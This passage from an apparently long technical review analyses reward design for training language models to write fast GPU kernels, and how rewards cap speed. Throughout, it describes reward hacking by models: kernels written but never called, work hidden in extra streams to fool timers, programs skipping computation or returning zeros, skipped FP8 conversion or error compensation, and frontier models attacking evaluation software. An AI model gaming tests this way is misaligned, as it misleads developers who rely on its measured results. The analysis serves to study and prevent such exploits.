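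This one program also raises CUDA-L1's headline result, the average speedup over 250 tasks, from about 2.65× to 3.12×. Six of the seven Level 1 and Level 2 tasks among CUDA-L1's ten largest speedups are on the list of flawed tasks. Without those six, the average would be about 2.13×, though some of their speedups may be real. The median of 1.42× would hardly change in either case, so it is a better guide to what the model usually achieves.

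### Dr. Kernel's uncalled kernels

Liu and colleagues trained Dr. Kernel to write kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU programming. Earlier work had tried to ensure that models wrote kernels by giving zero reward to any program without the line "@triton.jit", which marks a Triton kernel. Models could satisfy this rule by writing a kernel, never calling it, and doing the computation in ordinary PyTorch code.

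One such program, for layer normalization, checked whether it was running in PyTorch's training or evaluation mode and skipped the real computation during training. The harness used training mode, the default, so the measured speedup was much too high. Liu and colleagues therefore recorded which kernels ran, and marked a program as incorrect if none did in either mode.

The simpler version of the exploit can earn a high reward without an extreme speedup. A program that never calls its kernel and leaves all the work to PyTorch runs at about 1×. Dr. Kernel's reward is 1 plus the capped speedup, so this program would earn about 2 if it went undetected. A genuine kernel that runs at 1.2× earns 2.2 if it is correct and nothing if it fails, so trying to write one earns more on average only if it succeeds more than 91% of the time. For a policy that still makes many mistakes, leaving the kernel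 uncalled is a safe way to get most of the reward.

Training against the check reduced these exploits. In the 14-billion-parameter version of Dr. Kernel, their share on Level 2 tasks fell from about 20% at the start of training to about 3%. On Level 1, the trained model used them in 1.7% of cases. Liu and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter model without the check and evaluated it with the check turned on. Its Fast@1 stopped improving after about 50 steps, while an otherwise identical run with the check kept improving. Both runs used the same reward formula, so adding the check was enough to sustain progress.

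### Exploits under pass/fail rewards

AutoTriton is evidence against the idea that unlimited speed rewards are the main cause of exploits. Its developers rewarded correct Triton programs regardless of speed, and gave zero to code without the "@triton.jit" line. When Liu and colleagues evaluated the released model, they still found exploits in about 10% of its Level 1 output, including kernels that the code never called. Only 4.5% of its output on those tasks was both correct and at least as fast as the reference.

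Dr. Kernel's rate on the same tasks was 1.7%, even though its reward included speed. The comparison doesn't establish that speed rewards reduce exploits, because the two models also had different training data and different checks. Dr. Kernel was also trained against the same check that Liu and colleagues used to count exploits, so its remaining exploits could include some that the check doesn't detect. The comparison does show that a model trained on a pass/fail reward with a weak check can still produce many exploits.

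This fits how the rewards work. A program that never calls its kernel passes where a real kernel would probably fail, which helps under either reward. Hiding work in an extra stream only changes the measured time, so it earns nothing extra under a pass/fail reward. A pass/fail reward should therefore remove the incentive for timing exploits but not for programs that fake correctness or hand the work back to PyTorch.

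CUDA-L1 offers another partial comparison, because Li and colleagues rewarded speed only after a pass/fail stage. Before either, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on working programs from several models. They tried ordinary GRPO and their full method as alternatives for the speed stage, and report these results on the full benchmark:

| Version | Median speedup | Average speedup | Largest speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
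| After fine-tuning | 1.00× | 1.14× | 32.7× |
| After the pass/fail stage | 1.09× | 1.36× | 48.3× |
| After ordinary GRPO with a speed reward | 1.33× | 2.41× | 84.6× |
| Full method, with earlier programs in the prompt | 1.42× | 3.12× | 120× |

Between the pass/fail stage and the full method, the median speedup rose by 30%, while the largest became two and a half times as large. A reward that keeps growing with speed might produce this pattern, but both speed-trained versions also had more training than the pass/fail version, and the largest speedup comes from a single program. An evolutionary search with OpenAI's o1 reached 63.9× without changing the model's parameters, so speedups of this size don't require training for speed. The table doesn't count exploits, so it can't show whether they became more common.

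Neither comparison changes only the shape of the reward. A cleaner experiment would start several runs from the same checkpoint, with the same tasks and flawed harness, and vary only whether the reward is pass/fail, capped speedup or uncapped speedup. The researchers would then count exploits at regular intervals using tests that never affect the reward. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* already uses a similar separation, in which agents improve their code against one measure and the researchers judge it on held-back real tasks. It covers thousands of attempts by three frontier models to optimize GPU kernels and other algorithms.

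If the argument about incentives is right, uncalled kernels should appear in such an experiment under all three rewards, mostly while the policy is still unreliable. Timing exploits should spread only under the speed rewards. The difference between capped and uncapped speedup should depend on whether legitimate kernels can reach the cap.

### Frontier models on speed tasks

Recent frontier models still use exploits when someone asks them for fast code. Arledge (2026), in *KernelBench-Hard*, gave coding agents seven difficult kernel tasks on one of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. The score is the fraction of the hardware's peak performance that a kernel reaches, so it can't rise above 1. Two of the seven tasks nevertheless allow a high score without the intended work:

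- One task asks for matrix multiplication in FP8, an 8-bit number format. Agents can reach 80% to 90% of peak performance with 16-bit numbers and never do the 8-bit conversion. A model that judges the submissions catches some of these cases but not all.
- Another asks for softmax with Kahan compensation, a method that keeps track of rounding errors in long sums. Leaving out the compensation makes the kernel about twice as fast. It still passes, because the errors become visible only with extreme values that the test inputs don't contain.

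Limiting the score did not prevent either exploit. Both produce believable speeds, so a developer checking only for impossible ones would miss them. The second makes a kernel only twice as fast, which a legitimate optimization could easily match.

Large speedups can also be genuine. The funding proposal *kernelbench an independent benchmark for ai automated gpu kernel engineering* reports that, on a related set of tasks, Claude Fable 5 combined a whole computation into a single kernel that ran 18.7× as fast as the reference. The benchmark's author audits every result for reward hacking before publishing it and has disqualified several impressive ones.

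Similar behaviour also occurs in competitions. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues studied live contests in which people and coding agents submit GPU kernels and the evaluation code is public. They found exploits that ranged from manipulating the timer to producing scores that no physical chip could achieve.

Reward hacking also occurs outside kernel optimization, including on GSO, a benchmark on which models try to make existing software faster. The GSO team's *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that cases increased over several months, with frontier models attacking the evaluation software instead of optimizing the code. Other researchers had provoked cheating with contradictory tasks that no honest program could solve, but the GSO team found that realistic, difficult tasks were enough to provoke it.

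In 2025, Sydney Von Arx found that OpenAI's o3 hacked its reward in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering tasks that each take a person about a day. RE-Bench covers several kinds of work, so this is not a rate for speed tasks alone, and o3 is now an old model. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

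These results are hard to connect to the shape of a training reward because AI companies mostly keep their frontier models' rewards secret. A model that cheats on a speed task may have learned to do so from speed rewards, from pass/fail rewards on ordinary programming tasks, or from something else. The benchmark also creates its own pressure, because an agent that can time its program, change it and try again is searching for a faster measurement, whatever its developer rewarded in training.

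### When the exploits appeared

Two of the cases can be dated well enough to compare the exploits with the honest gains.

| Exploit | When it appeared | Honest progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA-L1's extra streams | During initial training | Median speedup of 1.42× in the final model, up from 1.09× before the speed reward |
| Dr. Kernel's uncalled kernels | At the start of reinforcement learning, in about 20% of programs | Fast@1 on Level 2 rose from 8.8% to 46.0% in the smaller version |

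Both are cases of early capture. CUDA-L1 began running work in extra streams, where the timer missed it, before it had made most of its real speed gains. Those came after the researchers fixed the timer. In Dr. Kernel, the exploits were already common when reinforcement learning began, so its speed reward can't have created them. The model had just learned to imitate 8,000 series of kernels written by GPT-5, and it may have picked up the exploits there or in its earlier training. Kevin reports a similar problem with a small model, which copied the reference because it could rarely write a correct kernel.

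The papers give only rough timing for the exploits. Li and colleagues don't say at which training step the extra streams appeared, or how fast the legitimate kernels were then. Liu and colleagues report the share of exploits only for the run with the check. For the run without it, they can show only that legitimate progress stopped after about 50 steps, long before the model had reached its potential.

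The clearest sign of useful speedups running out comes from a single task, the one that always returns zero. The three smaller changes in CUDA-L1's program have no effect without the shortcut, so they could raise the speed reward only in programs that already skipped the computation. Once it skipped the computation, the program ran about 29× as fast as the reference and had no useful work left to speed up, but the reward still rose to 120× as the program returned zeros faster. Across the whole benchmark, half of the model's programs ran no more than 1.42× as fast as their references.

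## Checking whether training stalled on small gains

Even when the reward keeps rising with speed, a policy may not find larger speedups. In some kernel-training runs, the policy stalled at speedups of a few per cent, although larger ones would have earned much more reward. Dr. Kernel is the best-studied case.

### Lazy optimization

Liu and colleagues use the term "lazy optimization" for kernels that are correct but too trivial to bring a meaningful speedup. In their example, the model writes a kernel for one simple step, a sum over channels, and leaves everything else to PyTorch. This isn't an exploit, because the kernel actually runs, its output is right and the measured time is accurate.

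Profiling, which records how long each part of a program takes, showed that this kernel accounted for 0.014% of the program's GPU time. (The paper also prints the ratio as 0.0014, which would be 0.14%, but either figure is negligible.) In a better solution that fused most of the operations, the model's kernels accounted for 86.15%.

Speeding up a minor step can't make the whole program much faster. Even if PyTorch's version of the sum had taken a hundred times as long as the new kernel, the program would be only about 1.4% faster. A 1.2× speedup requires removing a sixth of the total running time, and a 3× speedup requires removing two thirds.

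During training, Fast@1 on Level 2 kept rising, but Fast@1.2 flattened after about 100 steps. The policy was learning to beat PyTorch on more tasks, mostly by small margins. The reward cap doesn't explain this, because the reward counted speedups up to 3×. Even in the finished eight-billion-parameter (8B) model, only 1.5% of programs reached 2×.

### Two explanations and how they fared

Liu and colleagues first suspected unstable training. One piece of software generates the programs and another computes the updates, and small numerical differences make them assign different probabilities to the same token. The updates are therefore computed as if a slightly different policy had written the programs. To correct this, the researchers kept a program only if the two probabilities agreed to within 0.1% on average per token, and rejected it if they differed wildly on any single token. Training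 became much steadier, but Fast@1.2 levelled off at about the same value.

Their second explanation was that the reward didn't distinguish clearly enough between trivial changes and useful ones. They added a term for the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels, so that a correct program earned

reward = 1 + speedup (up to 3) + share of GPU time in generated kernels

They also filtered the training samples by this share. They dropped programs below 30%, always kept those above 40%, and kept those in between with a probability that increased with the share. With both changes, Fast@1.2 rose well above its earlier plateau.

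The reward was already higher for faster kernels, but the extra term probably helped partly because it made ambitious attempts less risky. Suppose a lazy kernel always passes and runs at 1.05×, for a reward of 2.05. The table shows how often a fuller rewrite must be correct to get a higher average reward in a single round, if its kernels take up 86% of GPU time.

| Speedup of the fuller rewrite | Success rate needed, original reward | Success rate needed, with the profiling term |
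|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 93% | 67% |
| 1.5× | 82% | 61% |
| 3× | 51% | 42% |

The profiling term also rewards rewrites that aren't fast yet. Speedup doesn't dominate the reward for slow kernels, although Liu and colleagues argue that it still dominates because the new term can't exceed 1. A program that does all its work in its own kernels at half the reference's speed gets a reward of 2.5, more than the lazy one. That could help a policy work towards a good rewrite, or teach it to write slow kernels that do all the work. Since Fast@1.2 rose, the second outcome evidently didn't dominate in this run.

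Their explanation of the filter is less convincing. A gradual cutoff between 30% and 40% worked better than a sharp one at 30%. They attribute this to keeping some weaker samples that a sharp cutoff would discard, but by their formula, the gradual version keeps fewer of these samples. The improvement may therefore have come from stricter filtering.

### How much the gap closed

The table compares the 8B Dr. Kernel with its starting model and with AutoTriton, another 8B model. All results are for Level 2, and the last column is Fast@1.2 divided by Fast@1.

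| Model | Reward in reinforcement learning | Fast@1 | Fast@1.2 | Share of faster kernels that reach 1.2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Kernel before reinforcement learning | None | 8.8% | 5.6% | 64% |
| Dr. Kernel, final | Speedup and profiling | 46.0% | 20.0% | 43% |
| AutoTriton | Pass/fail | 30.6% | 9.2% | 30% |

The rise from 5.6% to 20.0% spans all of reinforcement learning, including the gains made before the plateau, so the profiling changes account for only part of it. Liu and colleagues show the separate effect of those changes only as training curves. Even with the changes, small gains became more common relative to large ones. Part of that shift may come from tasks the policy learned to solve late, if those tasks offered less room for improvement.

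*AutoTriton* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a pass/fail reward, which didn't increase when a speedup went from 1.05× to 1.2×. Liu and colleagues cite its gap as another case of lazy optimization, but the gap isn't evidence that a speed reward failed, because the training didn't include one.

### Why an available reward may have no effect

Training can only reinforce programs that the policy writes, and large legitimate gains often need several changes that work only together. Suppose a fast kernel needs five changes and the policy gets each one right 40% of the time, independently of the others. All five are right in about 1% of attempts, so only 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain the fast kernel. A trivial improvement that needs one of the changes appears in almost every group. Partial rewrites of the fast kernel don't help, because a program with four correct changes and one bug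 fails the tests and gets no reward.

Some good changes also make the program slower at first. While training Dr. Kernel, Liu and colleagues saw the policy try to write convolutions in Triton. PyTorch runs convolutions with NVIDIA's cuDNN library, which engineers have tuned for years, and the small models couldn't match it. The models went back to fusing the operations around the convolution. A much better convolution kernel may have been possible, but the rewards for the policy's first attempts didn't reinforce that approach.

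Kevin's reward had no cap, and its policy behaved in much the same way. Baronio and colleagues found that on Level 2 tasks it fused only simple operations, such as ReLU, and left the convolution to PyTorch. They classed this as reward hacking, so their harness gave such programs zero. The two papers label the same behaviour differently, as cheating or laziness, depending on whether the task is to replace all of the PyTorch code or only to make it faster.

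Working in several rounds makes coordinated changes easier, because the policy can keep a working kernel and improve one thing at a time. In one layer-normalization task, Dr. Kernel first fused the operations, then tried different block sizes and similar settings, and then picked the best ones. The kernel's speedup rose from 1.04× to 1.21× and then 1.45×. Kevin shows a similar benefit from training over several rounds. Its single-round and multi-round versions both beat PyTorch on 43% of the test tasks, counting the best of 16 attempts with eight rounds each. But the multi-round version reached 1.5× on 20% of tasks, compared with 16% for the single-round version, and its average speedup was 1.10×, compared with 0.85×.

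### The same limit favours easy exploits

An exploit often needs only one change, or even an omission, such as never calling the kernel. If a policy produces an exploit once in 50 attempts, 28% of groups of 16 attempts will contain one, whereas a legitimate breakthrough that occurs once in 1,000 attempts will appear in only 1.6% of groups.

A stalled run can therefore still be vulnerable to cheating. The reward for large gains remains, and it can be earned with an exploit that measures as a 2× or 3× speedup, long before the policy nears the hardware limit.

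### Replications

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-kernel*, repeated Dr. Kernel's training and got a more pronounced stall than the original paper reports. These are their Level 2 results:

| Model | Fast@1 | Fast@1.2 | Fast@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 8.6% | 3.5% |
| 8B, after | 26.8% | 9.4% | 2.0% |
| 14B, before reinforcement learning | 20.9% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
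| 14B, after | 58.5% | 18.1% | 4.1% |

In the larger model, the share of kernels that beat PyTorch almost tripled, but the share that reached a 2× speedup didn't change. In the smaller model, Fast@1.2 rose by less than a point, compared with more than 14 points in the original paper. These results cast doubt on how reliably the profiling changes prevent a stall.

Fu and colleagues' own system gives the policy a library of "skills", which are short descriptions of optimization techniques that a model extracts from successful attempts. A new skill enters the library only if the policy achieves a sufficient speedup with it in a fresh attempt. An 8B model trained without skills reached 51.6% on Fast@1 but only 2.1% on Fast@2. With the library, Fast@1 was lower, at 44.8%, but Fast@2 rose to 7.9%. The policy's reward had the same form in both cases, so the larger speedups came from the skills rather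 than a steeper reward.

Without the skills at test time, the model's Fast@2 fell to 3.8%, so it had absorbed only part of what it used in training. The results also vary a lot between runs. The two 8B models trained without skills reached 26.8% and 51.6% on Fast@1, but both stayed at about 2% on Fast@2.

*KernelZero* tests this more directly, because it trained the same 7B model with and without the speed reward. In one setting, speed counted only when at least 90% of a group's programs were correct, which in groups of five means all five. The speed bonus was small, but in such groups GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the effect of its small size. After 80 steps, 11.00% of programs were correct and more than 1.5× as fast as the reference, compared with 9.75% without any speed reward, a difference of two or three tasks out of 200. Some individual gains were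 much larger. In a looser setting, the best of ten kernels for one matrix multiplication went from 0.12× the reference speed before reinforcement learning to 4.42× after it.

### Runs that didn't stall

*CUDA Agent* reached large speedups even though its reward stopped rising after a small one. A kernel earned the top reward once it cut the running time by more than 5% compared with both plain PyTorch and torch.compile, so a 2.8× speedup earned no more than a 1.1× speedup. The trained model averaged 2.80× the speed of torch.compile on Level 2, up from 0.50× for the model it started from.

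The conditions for exploration were much better than in Dr. Kernel's training. The starting model, Seed1.6, already solved 74% of Level 2 tasks correctly, and it could take up to 200 turns per task, with a profiler to show where the time went. Once a model can fuse a whole chain of operations, the resulting code may be far more than 5% faster. The two projects suggest that an uncapped speed reward is neither sufficient nor necessary for large gains.

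Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, used an uncapped reward equal to 1 divided by the running time. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on a single task from a GPU programming competition. The model's best kernel took 2,198 microseconds on an A100, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. On the newer H100, the times were closer, at 1,161 microseconds for the model and 1,371 for the best human entry.

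They had changed the training method because they expected ordinary reinforcement learning to settle on safe solutions. Maximizing average reward does little to encourage a risky, difficult change that might cut a kernel's runtime from 2,000 microseconds to 1,900. Their objective gives much more weight to the best programs in a group, and new attempts start from good earlier solutions so that improvements can accumulate. The run generated 512 programs at each of 50 steps, all for one task. Few developers could afford to do that for thousands of training tasks. The run also aimed for one excellent kernel, so it didn't matter if most of the policy's other programs were poor.

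### Telling a stall from a ceiling

A flat Fast@1.2 curve can mean either that the policy is stuck or that the tasks allow no further speedup. Hardware bounds can rule out the second explanation only when they are far above the measured speedups, as they are on average for Level 2.

An easy check is to see whether the policy already writes faster kernels than it usually delivers. With extra rounds at test time, the last kernel from the 14B Dr. Kernel reached a 1.2× speedup on Level 2 in 31.6% of cases. Taking the fastest kernel from all the rounds raised this to 47.8%, so the model's typical output was well below its best. A developer should time the fastest kernels again to rule out lucky measurements.

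The profiler can help explain a stall. If the model's kernels account for almost none of the running time, the policy is optimizing the wrong part of the program. If they account for most of it and the program is still slow, the policy has found the bottleneck but can't write a good kernel for it. A high share can also mean that the kernel is already close to its maximum speed, so this measure can't show whether further gains are possible.

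An expert's kernel is better evidence than a calculated bound because it proves that the speed is reachable. *RLPF* (2026), which trains models on feedback about running time, compares its programs with expert references as well as with the baseline. Some of the programs beat the baseline but are slower than the expert's, so the policy had room to improve on those tasks.

If no expert's kernel is available, a developer can keep the task and the GPU the same and change how the policy searches for solutions. In KernelZero's tests, 65.4% of single attempts at Level 2 tasks beat PyTorch when the model wrote Triton, but only 2.4% did when it wrote CUDA without calling NVIDIA's libraries. The hardware limit is the same for both languages, so the CUDA model can't have reached it on most of those tasks. If other searches, such as ones with more rounds or a stronger model, find nothing faster, a ceiling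 becomes more likely, though all of these searches may have missed the same idea.

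## Choosing a reward formula that levels off

A developer can reward speed only up to some point, so that a kernel measured at 100× gets no more reward than one at 3× or 4×. Several kernel projects do this, with formulas that differ in where the reward levels off, how it rises before that, and the reward for a failed program.

### Five published formulas

For Dr. Kernel, Liu and colleagues gave a correct kernel 1 point plus its speedup, counted only up to 3×. CudaPerf, the system in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, uses log₂ speedup, clipped to between −0.5 and 4. The reward therefore levels off at 16×, and all kernels slower than about 0.71× get the same reward.

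For AMDKernelVault, Liu and colleagues gave 0.4 points for compiling, 1.0 for correct output and up to 1.5 for the squared logarithm of the speedup, which reaches its maximum at 4×. *MusaCoder* describes this reward for a correct kernel:

reward = 1 + λ × (speedup − 1), with (speedup − 1) kept between 0 and ν_max

Here λ is the weight given to speed. The cap applies to the gain over the reference, so setting ν_max to 3 puts the limit at 4×, not 3×.

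*CUDA Agent* assigns rewards in steps. A kernel earns −1 if it fails, 1 if it is correct, 2 if it is correct and takes more than 5% less time than plain PyTorch, and 3 if it also beats torch.compile by that margin.

The table applies these formulas to the running example, where the reference takes 1.00 ms and no real kernel can exceed a 4× speedup. The torch.compile time of 0.40 ms is an assumption, and λ = 1 and ν_max = 3 are illustrative values for MusaCoder's formula.

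| Reward | Levels off at | 1× | 1.2× | 2× | 4×, fastest real kernel | 100×, exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin, for comparison | Never | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 100.3 |
| Dr. Kernel, without profiling term | 3× | 2 | 2.2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| CudaPerf, speed term | 16× | 0 | 0.26 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| AMDKernelVault | 4× | 1.4 | 1.43 | 1.78 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| MusaCoder | 4× | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| CUDA Agent | 2.63× | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

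Under four of the five bounded rewards, the exploit gets the same reward as the fastest real kernel. CudaPerf's speed term gives the exploit twice the reward of that kernel, because its cap of 16× is far above the speedup a real kernel can reach on this task.

CudaPerf's cap is hard to compare with the others, though, because its formula divides the running time of a sequential CPU program by that of the new GPU program. Moving a computation to a GPU can legitimately save far more time than improving code that already runs on one. On the project's own C programs, the trained model's geometric mean speedup was 11.02×, or 3.46 on the log₂ scale. (The geometric mean of n speedups is the nth root of their product, and one extreme value moves it much less than an ordinary average.) Many individual kernels therefore probably exceed the cap of 4, which corresponds to 16×, already, and the same cap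 can be too high for a different set of tasks.

CudaPerf adds a second reward term that its formula doesn't limit. The term is a small neural network's score for the structure of the code, based on features such as memory access patterns and the number of threads per block. A policy that has reached the speed cap can still raise its reward by writing code that the network scores highly, even if the code runs no faster. The term seems useful on average, since the geometric mean speedup on KernelBench fell from 6.41× to 4.3× without it. But a cap on speed makes the whole reward level off only if the other terms have limits too. Dr. Kernel's profiling term has one because it is a share of GPU time, which can't exceed 1.

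### Small gains and failed attempts

The formulas also differ in how much they reward small gains. A kernel that runs at 1.05× earns 0.05 more than one at 1× under Dr. Kernel's reward and 0.07 more under CudaPerf's, but only 0.002 more under AMDKernelVault's. AMDKernelVault's squared logarithm is nearly flat near 1×, so it gives almost no reward for lazy optimization.

Timing noise doesn't change CUDA Agent's stepped reward unless a kernel is near a threshold. If such a kernel saves 5.1% in one measurement and 4.9% in the next, its reward drops by a whole point.

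What a failed program earns also shifts the break-even point for an exploit. If a failure earns f instead of nothing, and h and e are again the rewards for an honest kernel and a successful exploit, the exploit pays when its success rate is above

(h − f) ÷ (e − f)

The next table assumes that honest kernels always pass, and that a failed exploit compiles but passes no tests.

| Reward | Reward for a failed exploit | Success rate needed against a 1.2× kernel | Against a 4× kernel |
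|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 0 | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| CudaPerf, speed term | −2 | 38% | 67% |
| AMDKernelVault | 0.4 | 41% | 100% |
| MusaCoder | −1 | 44% | 100% |
| Dr. Kernel | 0 | 55% | 100% |
| CUDA Agent | −1 | 75% | 100% |

CudaPerf deters exploits mostly through its penalty for failed programs. If they earned 0 instead, an exploit would need to succeed only 7% of the time to beat a 1.2× kernel. AMDKernelVault's credit for compiling gives the policy something to learn from when few programs are correct, but it also means a failed exploit loses less reward. If failed programs got no such credit, the success rate an exploit needs would rise from 41% to 49%.

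CUDA Agent's reward has the highest threshold because a kernel at 1.2× already earns 2 of the 3 available points. An exploit can add only one more point, while a failed attempt lowers the reward by three.

### A clip in the wrong units

CUDA-L1's reward smoothing clips normalized rewards at ±1.5. These rewards are measured in standard deviations, so the limit has no fixed relation to any speedup. Li and colleagues nevertheless explain the choice of 1.5 by saying that a 1.5× speedup over PyTorch is already a significant achievement.

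Two groups of four kernels show the difference:

| Speedups in the group | Normalized reward of the fastest | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1.01 | +1.73 | +1.50 |
| 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6 | +1.34 | +1.34 |

The clip reduces the reward for a kernel that is 1% faster than the reference, but not for one with a 6× speedup. The important factor is how far ahead the fastest kernel is of the others in its group.

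The clip limits how much one program can influence an update. In a group of 16, it cuts a lone winner's normalized reward from 3.87 to 1.5. Li and colleagues intended it to apply to any sudden jump in reward, legitimate or not, so it slows real breakthroughs as well as exploits. The clip doesn't make the speed reward level off, because a kernel can still earn more by being faster than the rest of its group, however fast they already are. A developer who wants the reward to stop rising at a 1.5× speedup has to cap the speedup before normalizing it.

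### CUDA Agent's comparison

*CUDA Agent* provides the most direct test of a bounded speed reward. It compares two versions of the model, one trained with the stepped reward and the other with the raw speed ratio, which is torch.compile's running time divided by the new kernel's. Incorrect programs earned −1 in both versions. The table gives their results on all 250 KernelBench tasks, along with those of Seed1.6, the model both started from.

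| Model | Correct | Faster than plain PyTorch | Faster than torch.compile | Mean speedup over plain PyTorch | Mean speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6, before training | 74.0% | 43.6% | 27.2% | 0.95× | 0.69× |
| Trained with the raw speed ratio | 96.8% | 90.4% | 60.4% | 1.70× | 1.25× |
| Trained with steps | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 2.60× | 2.11× |

The means are geometric and cover only correct programs, using the fastest solution the agent found for each task. Correctness was similar under both rewards, but the version trained with the stepped reward beat torch.compile on 242 tasks, compared with 151 for the other version.

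The developers' two reasons are that raw speedups contain outliers and that they favour kernels that are easy to speed up. Suppose one task allows a speedup of at most 1.2× and another allows 10×. Going from 1× to 1.2× on the first task adds 0.2 to the raw reward, while going from 5× to 10× on the second adds 5. A policy that maximizes the average raw reward therefore gains most by working on the second task, where it already beats the baseline easily. With the stepped reward, the first improvement can add two points and the second adds nothing, so the policy gains more from tasks where it hasn't yet beaten the baseline.

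This explanation depends partly on the training algorithm. CUDA Agent uses PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the reward and reinforces programs that do better than predicted. As the paper describes it, PPO doesn't rescale the rewards for each task as GRPO does. With GRPO's rescaling, both improvements could produce equally large updates, and the bias toward easy tasks would be much weaker. A ratio with extreme values may also be harder for a critic to predict than a score with four levels. The result is therefore stronger evidence about PPO than about GRPO.

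The choice of metrics also favors the stepped reward. The share of programs faster than torch.compile is almost the same as the share that earn 3 points, so only the stepped version was trained for that result. Training on the raw ratio maximizes the ordinary average speedup, which the comparison doesn't include. But the stepped reward also won by a wide margin on the geometric mean, which is a fairer test.

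One reward is continuous and has no cap, while the other has steps, a cap and an extra comparison with plain PyTorch, so the test can't show which of these caused the different results. A third run with the ratio capped at 2× or 3× would have separated the effect of the cap from that of the steps.

The comparison didn't count exploits, so it can't show whether the raw ratio encouraged them. The results suggest that undetected exploits weren't common, since they would have raised the measured speedup. If ten of the 242 correct programs had been exploits measured at 100×, the other 232 would have averaged about 1.04×. The environment also blocked several known exploits by protecting the test scripts from changes, prohibiting calls to many of PyTorch's ready-made operations, and excluding training tasks with constant outputs. The raw ratio might do more harm in an environment with weaker protections.

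### How much the exact cap matters

Liu and colleagues rate the sensitivity of AMDKernelVault's training to the cap as "low", compared with "high" for the compiling credit. They give no results for different caps, so the size of the effect is unknown.

They explain that typical speedups during training were well below the point where the reward levels off. The trained model averaged 1.46× on one benchmark of Triton kernels and 1.61× on another. If few kernels reach 4×, moving the cap to 5× or 6× will change little. This result reflects the policy's ability more than the effect of caps in general, and a stronger policy could be much more sensitive to the cap.

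Some of the model's kernels exceeded the limit. Liu and colleagues describe five medium-to-hard examples, with speedups of 2.17×, 4.22×, 5.18×, 6.79× and 9.13×. The last four earned the same maximum reward, so the reward did not favor the 9.13× kernel over the 4.22× one. These are selected examples, but they show that the cap can affect real improvements.

The finding also concerns the cap's exact value, not whether to have one. Liu and colleagues say the cap protected late training from noisy measurements above 15×. Without it, a measurement of 15× would earn 5.7 points for speed instead of 1.5. Since their algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the whole difference would enter the update.

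So the two projects' findings are compatible. CUDA Agent replaced the entire reward scale, which had a large effect, while AMDKernelVault's finding is about where to set a limit that most kernels never reached.

### What a cap changes

Consider again a group with speedups of 1, 2, 3 and 100, where the last is an exploit. These are the GRPO advantages with and without a cap at 3×:

| Program | Advantage without a cap | Advantage with a cap at 3× |
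|---|---|---|
| Honest, 1× | −0.60 | −1.51 |
| Honest, 2× | −0.58 | −0.30 |
| Honest, 3× | −0.55 | +0.90 |
| Exploit, 100× | +1.73 | +0.90 |

With the cap, training reinforces the honest 3× kernel instead of discouraging it, and clearly separates it from the slower ones. But it reinforces the exploit just as much, because the cap removes the exploit's lead over the best honest kernels without penalizing the exploit.

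The cap helps far less if the honest kernels are still slow. In a group with speedups of 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 100, the exploit gets +1.73 with or without a cap at 3×. The honest 1.2× kernel gets −0.58 without the cap and −0.45 with it, so training makes it less likely either way. This happens in early capture, and only a better test can fix it.

The cap has a much larger effect in an algorithm that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, where it reduces the exploit's advantage in this second group from 74.2 to 1.4. The exploit still scores highest, but one such program no longer outweighs the rest of the batch.

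Once all the correct kernels in a group reach the cap, the speed reward works like a pass/fail reward. This shift from speed to reliability may be good for kernels that people will use.

A low cap also gives no extra reward for real speedups beyond it, but how much this matters depends on how the developer values speed. If the reference takes 1.00 ms, a 3× cap rewards every reduction in runtime down to 0.33 ms. The table compares that saving with the largest possible one.

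| Legitimate ceiling | Shortest real time | Largest possible saving | Part of it that a 3× cap rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 0.25 ms | 0.75 ms | 89% |
| 10× | 0.10 ms | 0.90 ms | 74% |
| 40× | 0.025 ms | 0.975 ms | 68% |

Even with a ceiling of 40×, a kernel at the 3× cap saves about two thirds of the time a user could save on each run. A developer who cares about runs per hour would lose much more, because a 40× kernel completes more than 13 times as many as a 3× kernel.

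The policy may also go well past the cap without any reward for doing so, as CUDA Agent's did.

### Satisficing and quantilizers

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A capped speed reward sets this kind of standard, since the policy earns the same reward for every program that reaches the cap.

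A reward that levels off has a weakness, because a 4× kernel and a 100× exploit can earn the same amount. Which of the two the policy ends up writing then depends on which it finds first and how reliably each passes the tests.

In *Quantilizers*, Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed a way to limit the risk from options like this. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a reasonably safe source of ordinary options. It ranks these options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 10%, for example, a developer could generate 100 kernels with a model that hasn't been trained for speed and choose one at random from the ten fastest.

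This guarantees that, for any cost that is never negative,

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ average cost under the base distribution ÷ q

The quantilizer chooses only from a fraction q of the base distribution, so no option can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. If the base model writes an exploit once in 1,000 programs, choosing from the fastest 10% produces one at most 1% of the time. If the developer always takes the fastest of 100 programs, and an exploit always measures fastest, the risk is 9.5%. The 1/q limit holds even if nobody knows which programs are exploits or how much harm they do.

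It does rest on several assumptions:

- Costly options must be rare in the base distribution. Exploits made up about 20% of Dr. Kernel's programs at the start of reinforcement learning. With that base and q = 10%, the formula only says that at most 200% of the choices will be exploits, which is no guarantee at all.
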